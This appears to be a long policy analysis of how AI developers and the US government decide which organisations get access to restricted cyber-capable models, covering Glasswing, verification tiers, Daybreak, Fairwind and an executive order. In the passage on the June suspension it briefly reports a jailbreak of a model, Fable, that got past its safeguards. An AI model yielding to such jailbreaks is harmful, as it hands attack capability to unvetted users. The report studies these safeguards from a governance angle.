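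Focusing on shared code also misses flaws that only an operator can find. A hospital may have connected a secure product to an insecure network or written its own software to link two old systems, and no vendor's patch will fix either problem. Anthropic expected members to use Mythos Preview to test compiled programs without their source code, among other tasks. An operator with access might therefore be able to check a product whose vendor is not a member, which is a good reason to admit some operators as well as their suppliers.

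Several launch partners also have business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run cloud platforms through which participants can use Mythos Preview, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic is $25 billion, according to a Capacity headline. All three companies would be strong candidates without those ties, so their selection doesn't show that Anthropic favoured them. The doubtful cases would be further down the list, where many organisations have similar claims to a place, and outsiders can't examine those cases.

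### What members received and what they owed

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

At those prices, a model can read a program with a million lines of code for $250, assuming perhaps ten tokens a line, or 10 million input tokens. Writing a million tokens of analysis adds $125. But a serious search for flaws goes over the code many times, and 1,000 such passes would cost $375,000.

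Anthropic did not publish how it would divide the credits, and it did not mention an increase in its June announcement. An equal split among 200 members would give each of them $500,000, enough for one search of this kind. Amazon takes in that much revenue about every 22 seconds, but a small vendor or a nonprofit might not be able to afford to take part without it. Under an equal split, much of the money would have gone to companies that didn't need it.

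Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security. It gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two projects that work to make open-source software safer, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source programs. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations. Both can help with repair, which is the bottleneck. Cash can pay maintainers to do this work, and many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, so the split may be less lopsided than it looks.

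The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list these requirements, so an organisation that wanted to join could not learn from it what to fix before applying. Strict requirements make a leak less likely, but they also tend to exclude organisations with weak security, some of which need help the most.

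Partners also agreed to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Some flexibility makes sense, because a company may have promised its customers confidentiality, and sharing details of an unrepaired flaw gives attackers more places to steal them from. But the wording sets no minimum, so a security firm could withhold a useful technique from its competitors and still claim to have complied.

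Members shared information with each other. Anthropic promised everyone else a public report within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose. It published an update on the partners' findings in May. In June it also offered "trusted security teams", on request, the search tools it had built for partners, again without defining who counted as trusted.

### Lobbying for a place

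Organisations outside the programme soon began asking to join. Ten days after the launch, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that three Indian financial technology companies, One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, had pressed Anthropic for access so they could look for flaws in their own systems. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations had spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview, and security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators were rushing to get the most advanced models.

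Some lobbying is useful to a developer. A payments company knows which of its systems are old and how many merchants depend on them, and Anthropic might not learn this otherwise. But without a public application process, companies have the best chance of a hearing if they already have a contact at Anthropic or can pay someone to find one. A town's water department is unlikely to have a contact or the money to find one. The public record also doesn't show how much the lobbying achieved. The Free Press Journal lists India among the countries that gained access in June, but it doesn't identify the Indian members.

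Anthropic's pages on Glasswing don't include a full member list, a scoring method or a way to appeal a refusal. On 1 December, Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* still named only the eleven launch partners. Cloudflare and the nine organisations in the Financial Times report bring the known members to 21 out of about 200. Nine of the launch partners are Fortune 500 companies, but with so few members known, the same proportion can't be assumed for the whole programme, especially as Anthropic deliberately made the June group more varied.

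There is a reasonable case for keeping the member list private. Criminals could use a published list to choose targets, and some members may not want it known that they are working through a backlog of unrepaired flaws. These reasons apply much less to the selection rules. Anthropic could have explained how it weighs the number of people at risk against an applicant's ability to make repairs, and given rejected organisations a way to ask for a review, without identifying any members.

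In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. For now Anthropic makes the decisions itself, though it opened a formal application process on 6 October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Existing Glasswing members are moving into the program's Specialized Access tier.

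## How organisations qualify through verification tiers

On 6 October Anthropic began accepting applications for direct access to its Mythos models, which it had previously given only to organisations it picked. The new version of its Cyber Verification Program has three tiers with published requirements. OpenAI and Google also take applications for their cyber models. A security team can now find out most of what it needs to qualify, although the developers still use considerable discretion in granting the highest levels of access.

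### From invitation to application

On 5 February, two months before Project Glasswing, OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company began to check who was asking because defenders and attackers may make identical requests. Researchers who needed models with even fewer refusals could only express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

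OpenAI widened the pilot in April, letting individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that existing members could reach further tiers by giving more proof that they were defenders. The first version of Daybreak followed in May. According to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, it had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with trusted access for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as simulated attacks. In August OpenAI reorganised trusted access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

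Any defender can request access from OpenAI, and a small firm doesn't need a contact at the company to be considered. OpenAI has argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but this overstates the difference from Glasswing because OpenAI still approves or rejects every request.

Anthropic took longer to reach the same point. In a footnote to its April announcement, it promised a verification programme for security professionals whose work its new safeguards would block. The first version had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful model classes. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out a plan to add Mythos, and the October version included it.

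Mythos has also become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

### From identity check to activation

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an owner or administrator of the organisation's account applies through an online portal, once for the whole organisation. They have to choose the right account, because approval doesn't carry over to another one. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account as a separate organisation from its account on the Claude Console, which developers use to build software on the models.

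Anthropic then checks identity. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant describes the security work, supplies any evidence the tier requires and attests that the organisation has certain security controls. Anthropic doesn't ask for proof of most of these controls, though the Console enforces some of the rules automatically.

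Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access, the lowest tier, within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand is making Red Team reviews late. It sets no target for Specialized Access. The two-day target is shorter than the seven business days Anthropic was quoting in October for applications in general. Applicants for a higher tier who already qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait.

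In July Anthropic wrote that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and can use the public models in the meantime.

Many users still don't have access after their organisation is approved. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator has to assign the new access to particular roles. On the Console, the administrator assigns it to a separate workspace, which stays inactive until its settings meet the security rules. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. Most Amazon Bedrock customers can't join yet, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires.

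OpenAI's process is similar. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. After approval, the administrator enables Daybreak for chosen users or projects. In most cases the model still refuses as usual until someone also switches Daybreak on for the request, so an approved team that keeps seeing refusals may have missed a setting.

The table compares these tiers with Google's Fairwind Program, which Google DeepMind describes as early access for "high-priority defenders" such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services (*Fairwind Program*).

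| Programme and tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Work for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | With separate approval |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | With separate approval |
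| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | With separate approval |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, testing of patches | Organisations and individuals | No number given | Only through the partner programme |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, vulnerability research | Organisations | No number given | Only through the partner programme |
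| Google, Fairwind | Finding and fixing flaws, authorised threat simulation, malware analysis | Organisations | Internal security teams only | No sharing or resale of access |

### What Anthropic requires at each tier

Defense Access is for people who protect systems, including employees outside the security team who regularly do security work. Anthropic also lists operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug hunters and individual researchers among the tier's intended users. Defense Access and the higher tiers all provide Mythos 5.2, but their safeguards allow different cyber requests.

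An organisation applying for Defense Access attests that its staff log in with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password. It must also replace its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Anyone who copies a key can use the account, but only until the key is replaced, which is a week at most.

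From 15 December, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware security key that won't work on a fake login page, and bans static and long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that organisations move to Workload Identity Federation, which its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) introduced in June. With this method, a program proves its identity through the organisation's own login system and receives a credential that works only for specified purposes and soon expires, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it.

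Red Team Access is for people who mainly do offensive security work. A red team attacks an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses before a real intruder does. Applicants must already have phishing-resistant authentication, and they attest to background checks, accounts on the company's own domain, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. The traffic limits make it harder for an AI agent, or a thief using one, to reach systems outside the test.

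The evidence depends on who is applying. An established testing firm needs one item, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these needs four:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a client reference, test report or redacted contract from the past year

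This gives small firms a way in, though a lone expert without a formal business can't use it.

A company with its own red team has more to prepare. It must name the team and its lead, give an approximate headcount and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also prove that it has a security programme, for instance with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year, and show that the team is competent through certifications, published work or a redacted internal test report. Operators of critical infrastructure can cite a security obligation in their sector as proof of the programme, but they must also supply their listing in a sector registry.

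No tier allows denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or physical damage, even if the owner of the systems agrees. Safeguards outside cybersecurity, such as those for biology, also stay on.

### Specialized Access and the Glasswing members

Specialized Access is for teams that carry out high-risk tests on critical systems. Anthropic's examples are flight operating systems, power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. An applicant needs single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection, in addition to the Red Team controls. It must also show that it has permission to test such systems and describe what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

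Anthropic states that running critical infrastructure "doesn't by itself qualify organizations for Specialized Access", and that Defense Access suits most operators. This is reasonable for daily work, because a hospital dealing with ransomware needs help to analyse the malware and fix the vulnerability, and has little use for new attack techniques. But it means that an operator millions of people depend on can still receive the lowest tier.

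Existing members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models. There is a practical case for this, since Anthropic had already vetted them and many were still repairing flaws. But Anthropic chose them largely for how many people depend on their software, and a company can write widely used software without ever testing a power grid. Two companies with the same skills and the same work could now hold different tiers because Anthropic picked only one of them for Glasswing before October.

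The transfer may also be hard to reconcile with another of the new rules. In October Anthropic said it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. If the Financial Times was right that NATO joined Glasswing in June, a military alliance is among the organisations moving into the top tier. Anthropic may have good reasons for that, but an outside applicant can't learn from the published rules how much this caution affects its decisions.

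Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. Applicants have less control over this risk than over their login systems, which they can improve in a few weeks, because they cannot change their country's laws.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's latest rules make Daybreak Blue less useful than it was in August. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra, it does so only if the user's organisation also has Red approval. Only Red reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the general models that OpenAI released in November.

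A defender with Blue alone must either use an older model or accept the ordinary safeguards on the newest one. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, includes the newest Mythos model. For a small security team that can't qualify for a higher tier, this may be the most important difference between the two programmes.

In August OpenAI offered both its Blue and Red tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although a few may hold it as an exception. An independent researcher who finds flaws in other people's software is therefore limited to Blue at OpenAI and Defense Access at Anthropic, unless they set up a business.

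Every organisation with Red can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval, and OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup before turning it on. Requests from the organisation's own software must then come from a project with Red enabled and from an approved internet address. The address restriction should make a stolen key useless to an attacker who can't also get into the organisation's network.

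OpenAI says a commercial agreement or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. The company considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A security vendor can meet that last criterion more easily than a water utility that wants to protect its own pumps. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't give an itemised list of evidence, so applicants can't easily judge their chances beforehand.

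The number of approved users is also unclear. CyberScoop reported in May that trusted access had grown to thousands of individuals and organisations. A September figure of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces is unconfirmed, and it is not comparable with the May figure because one organisation can have several workspaces.

### Using the models to serve customers

Many small organisations buy their security from outside providers, so it matters whether an approved company can use a restricted model on a customer's behalf. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid this by default and allow it by separate arrangement.

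Anthropic bases its rules on how directly the customer can use the model. It argued in August that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try different prompts until the model does something harmful. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert can't do this. This seems right for patches, though a detailed report on an unrepaired flaw would still help an attacker who obtained it.

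The first permitted arrangement is a managed service, in which the security firm's staff use Claude to examine a customer's systems, review the results and hand over a finished report or repaired code. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The second is a constrained product, which is software that customers run themselves but can't use to direct the model. A scanner that returns a list of suggested patches could qualify.

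In October, Anthropic opened applications for managed services, but companies could only express interest in offering products. It now also accepts constrained products, but only with Defense Access and if Anthropic can retain the data. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model freely. Each service or product needs its own approval, which takes about a week, and a company officer has to sign off. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

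OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval covers internal work only. Members can't resell access, build it into a product or let outside users reach it. They may test systems that belong to others if they have explicit permission, but they can't offer this testing as a service to customers under this approval.

To do that, they need to join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including the consultancies Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC and the security firms NCC Group, Sophos and Fortinet. Partners can use Blue or Red in their products and services. Only the partner has access to the model. The partner agrees the limits of each job with the customer and reviews the findings. Other security companies and consultancies can ask to join.

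Google doesn't let members of Fairwind share, redistribute or sell access to its models. Only members' internal security, incident response and testing teams may use the models, and members must keep track of who does.

### Google's 13-day restriction on Gemini 4 Argon

Google began with a much less open process. In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that would give only governments and trusted partners access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model trained to find and patch flaws. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria at that point.

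Fairwind replaced the pilot on 2 September. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) announced more than 650 partners and named three priority groups, which are governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so those that aren't yet customers have to start with Google Cloud. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws, with public models.

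Google then used Fairwind to restrict access to a general-purpose model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the new frontier model on 30 September as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence. Only some Fairwind partners received it at first, according to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon*. They had to use phishing-resistant authentication, control which employees had access and record its use. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon, il nuovo frontier model di Google* attributes the gradual release to Google's talks with the US government.

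Google gave no date for a public release, as Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted at the time, and said only that paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan would get access first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that Argon was available to everyone.

The restriction lasted 13 days, about as long as Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3, so few operators could have installed new patches in time. It also gave the chosen partners early use of a model for legal and financial work, which has little to do with defending infrastructure. Any commercial advantage was probably small because the period was short. Google's specialised cyber models remain restricted to Fairwind.

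### A regional electricity company applies

Suppose a regional electricity distributor employs five security staff, who monitor the network, respond to incidents and manage software updates. An outside firm tests the company's defences once a year. The company already has business accounts with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The company could readily qualify for Defense Access. Anthropic names infrastructure operators among the intended users, and there is no default limit on how many people can take part. The company would verify its registration, describe its work and attest to the two security controls, and might have an answer in two days. Its staff could then ask Mythos 5.2 to analyse a malicious email attachment or check whether attackers could exploit a reported flaw in the company's remote-access software.

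The changes on 15 December could cause a team of five more trouble than the application. Five hardware keys are cheap and easy to hand out, but if the team runs automatic scans with an API key, someone who also handles incidents has to connect those scans to the company's login system in place of the API key.

Red Team Access would be much harder to get because the company has no red team. It could probably meet the requirement for a security programme by citing its sector's rules, and a registry listing shouldn't be a problem if its sector has a registry. Anthropic sets no minimum size, so the company could train two of its five security employees to carry out regular authorised attacks and then apply. But that would take up to 40% of its security staff away from daily defence, which isn't worthwhile for most small utilities.

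The electricity company can't apply on behalf of its outside testers, because Anthropic requires the testing firm to apply itself. The firm also needs approval for a managed service because the electricity company is its customer. Red Team Access would probably be enough for a test of the office network. A test of the systems that control the grid could require Specialized Access, since Anthropic uses power grids as an example of what that tier is for. A testing firm with only Red Team Access may therefore not get the model's full help in testing the most dangerous part of the company's network.

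The company itself would almost certainly not qualify for Specialized Access. It can authorise tests of its own grid, but it doesn't do that kind of testing and couldn't describe work that Red Team Access blocks. Yet if Anthropic had admitted it to Glasswing in June, it would now be moving into Specialized Access with the same five employees.

At OpenAI, the company would probably get Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends as the starting point for most security teams. The company would then get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Sol. As a business, it could also apply for Red, but it would have to explain why it needs access for advanced attack work when none of its staff do that work. GPT-6 Cyber would require another approval. Spending more on OpenAI's products wouldn't guarantee access to Red or GPT-6 Cyber.

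The company could instead hire one of OpenAI's partners, such as NCC Group, to test its systems with a Red model and then help with repairs. It wouldn't need its own Daybreak approval. This is likely to be the most practical way for it to benefit from the stronger models, if it can afford the fee.

Small utilities sometimes share security staff, so this company's team might also watch the networks of two neighbouring electricity cooperatives. If the cooperatives are separate organisations, Anthropic would count that work as external use, and the company would need approval for a managed service before it used its Defense Access to help them. OpenAI would direct the company to its partner programme, which is meant for security companies, service providers and consultancies.

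## How the US government influences who gets access

The US government can override developers' choices about who gets a model. In June 2026 an export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer, and officials then decided which organisations could regain access to one of them. OpenAI gave only about 20 customers access to its next model at the government's request. Officials had not yet finished designing a voluntary system for such cases, and they have apparently kept its rules secret since.

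### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its second group of Glasswing partners. The order tells several agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials.

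The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to promote secure innovation and make critical infrastructure more secure. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for this choice, and reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days.

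The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models, so a developer can decline to take part. But the disclaimer applies only to this part of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used its power over exports against Anthropic ten days later. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a voluntary framework can become an expected standard once most large companies join, and that companies outside it may then face informal pressure.

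The order also directs CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must also form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm the findings and decide which repairs are most urgent. If it works, the clearinghouse could keep maintainers from receiving the same report from several companies.

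None of this entitles a small operator to use a model. The order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a rural hospital that asked for access and got no answer couldn't sue under the order.

### What the 30 days come before

Under the order, government vetting of up to 30 days comes before release to trusted partners, as a Reuters report in TechCentral correctly explains. Press accounts often get this detail wrong. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, described the vetting as coming before public release. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) likewise wrote only of access "before release" in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

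If a developer gave the government a covered model on 1 March and used the full period, trusted partners would get it on 31 March. The public might get it in April, in September or never, because the order limits the government's period but not how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

A government review also shortens the partners' head start, unless rival developers slow down too. The fast installer in the earlier example had only about five weeks to spare before GLM-5.3 caught up, and a 30-day review beforehand would have cut this to less than a week. The government could offset some of this loss by searching for flaws during its review and reporting them to vendors.

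### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, but can also apply when a company shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. The directive therefore covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

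Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate US citizens from other users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said its other models were unaffected, so Glasswing members should still have been able to use Mythos Preview.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had identified a few minor, publicly known flaws. According to the company, other available models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic complied but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models.

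On 26 June the Commerce Department partly reversed the directive. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. These organisations could use Mythos 5 and give their foreign employees access. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. The controls stayed in place for everyone else, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

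*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were approved, but that it was unclear which ones. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, so some members, particularly those abroad, probably still couldn't use Mythos 5.

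The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also added cybersecurity safeguards during the talks.

### The first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Anthropic directive, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked OpenAI to stagger the release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name.

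Accounts differ on how much the government controlled which customers got access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". This could mean that OpenAI chose the customers and sent officials a list. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the customers. The Information quoted a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

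Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI proposed the customers and officials could reject them. Altman complained publicly about "the government picking the customers", which he would have had little reason to do if officials had only received a list. So the government probably approved the customers, but the evidence is weaker than for Mythos 5, where an official letter refers to a list of permitted organisations. There is no public record of officials rejecting anyone OpenAI proposed.

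The June preview did not follow the procedure in the executive order either, because the framework did not yet exist. OpenAI called its first customers "trusted partners", but this was the company's own term, not a status granted under published government rules. De Mooy argues that the process rested on government pressure and had no legal basis, and that the developers probably thought resisting would hurt them more than complying. Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier had shown how damaging a dispute could be.

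The preview ended on 9 July, when OpenAI released the model publicly after what it called a green light from the government. Altman described the preceding weeks as a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026).

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Two days later, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official had confirmed this without giving details, and that the administration would discuss the framework with industry the next day. The White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

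Some companies got a preview of the review framework, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left out smaller developers and those that publish open models. Large developers could therefore prepare for a review, while small ones had to guess the rules.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret, but called for the standards, requirements and structure to be public. The signatories included conservative and free-market groups, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and, on the left, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They argued that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies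 could entrench those companies' models.

There was no sign by early December that the White House had published its framework for testing AI models, though the last explicit confirmation that it had not is older. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework had still not been released. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public criteria for trusted partners.

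US officials met six large technology companies on 3 December to discuss a separate AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes commitments that include internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. These commitments concern how companies supervise their own models, not which organisations get early access.

### The case for government involvement

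Governments know things about threats that developers don't. For example, the NSA might learn that a foreign state has broken into a particular brand of water-pump controller. It might not be able to tell Anthropic this without revealing how it found out, but it could ask Anthropic to give the manufacturer early access. Anthropic couldn't tell that the manufacturer was urgent from its own estimate of how many people an attack could affect.

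Governments are also responsible for essential services whether or not the operators are attractive customers. A developer selling software has less reason to spend time on a rural hospital with a small budget and no security team.

A government role has broad support. Victoria Espinel, who heads the software industry's Business Software Alliance, welcomed a phased approach that puts critical infrastructure first, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. OpenAI went further than the order on the day Trump signed it, calling for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

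These are good reasons to consult the government, but they don't show that it chose well in June. The public wouldn't know whether officials had used secret intelligence to put a vulnerable manufacturer on the Mythos 5 list or had simply listed companies with good contacts in Washington. The NSA also has a possible conflict of interest, because its work includes breaking into foreign computer systems and unrepaired flaws can help it do that. However, the order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it receives.

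### Did the June restrictions reduce the risk?

OpenAI objected that the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The preview included only about 20 customers, so it excluded most of the defenders OpenAI had already approved for other models. But the delay lasted only 13 days, and some of that time was spent testing safeguards that would later protect everyone. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in selling the model sooner.

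OpenAI objected to the government choosing the customers, not to government testing. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea". But OpenAI chooses the customers for its own restricted models, and outsiders can't check those decisions either. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which most customers want for ordinary work, than for a model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI itself restricts.

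Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, questioned whether the Anthropic directive had any factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks unique to Fable compared with other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, the suspension took a tool away from defenders while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

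Stamos hadn't seen any secret evidence the government may have had. There was also reason to worry about even a minor jailbreak, because Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and a method that gets slightly past its safeguards might lead to one that unlocks much more. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

But the directive was poorly suited to that danger because it distinguished users by nationality, which does little to identify attackers. An American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a Canadian defending a US hospital could not. Anthropic shut the models down completely, which cut off criminals but also every defender. The directive also covered Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had offered that model only to a vetted group and the reported jailbreak concerned Fable.

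The government later lifted the controls, but that doesn't settle the dispute. The new safeguards may have fixed a serious problem, or the government may have realised the original finding was minor. There is no good way to tell which without published reasons.

### De Mooy's standards for a review

De Mooy accepts that the government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects that officials have too much discretion. She argues that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the process. The table compares her proposals with what the order and other public information showed in early December. The secret framework may contain better answers.

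| Question | De Mooy's proposed standard | What was public in December |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Published categories of capability, standard of evidence and decision process | The NSA director decides, using a secret threshold |
| How long can a review last? | A fixed maximum, with release as the default when time runs out | Up to 30 days, with no rule on extensions or what happens at the end |
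| Who gets early access? | Published criteria for choosing organisations | Joint selection by developers and government, with no criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority | No appeal process in the order |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | No duty in the order to publish results |

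Applied to the GPT-5.6 preview, her second standard would have required officials to finish their review within a fixed time, give written reasons and choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay. To restrict the model for longer, they would have had to name the law that allowed it. OpenAI instead announced that wider release would follow "in the coming weeks", so customers had no date to plan around.

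Under the default, if the government finds a serious problem on the last day, a model might go on sale before officials can gather enough evidence for a legal restriction. De Mooy's proposal allows a limited delay while they gather it, so the risk seems manageable if the law gives them a power they can use quickly. Existing export controls can be applied quickly, as Anthropic's case showed, but they are poorly suited to stopping an American from misusing a model in the United States.

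De Mooy also wants penalties when the reviewers fail to report. They would then have to notify Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal investigator), and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. This goes further than the 28 organisations' letter, which mainly asks the administration to publish what it has already written.

### Can the threshold be public if the tests are secret?

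De Mooy takes the export-control system as a model. Under that system, the government has published thresholds for decades while keeping some of its assessment methods secret. The encryption rules, for example, have used key length in bits. A company could compare its product with the published limit to see whether the rules applied, without knowing how the government would try to break the encryption.

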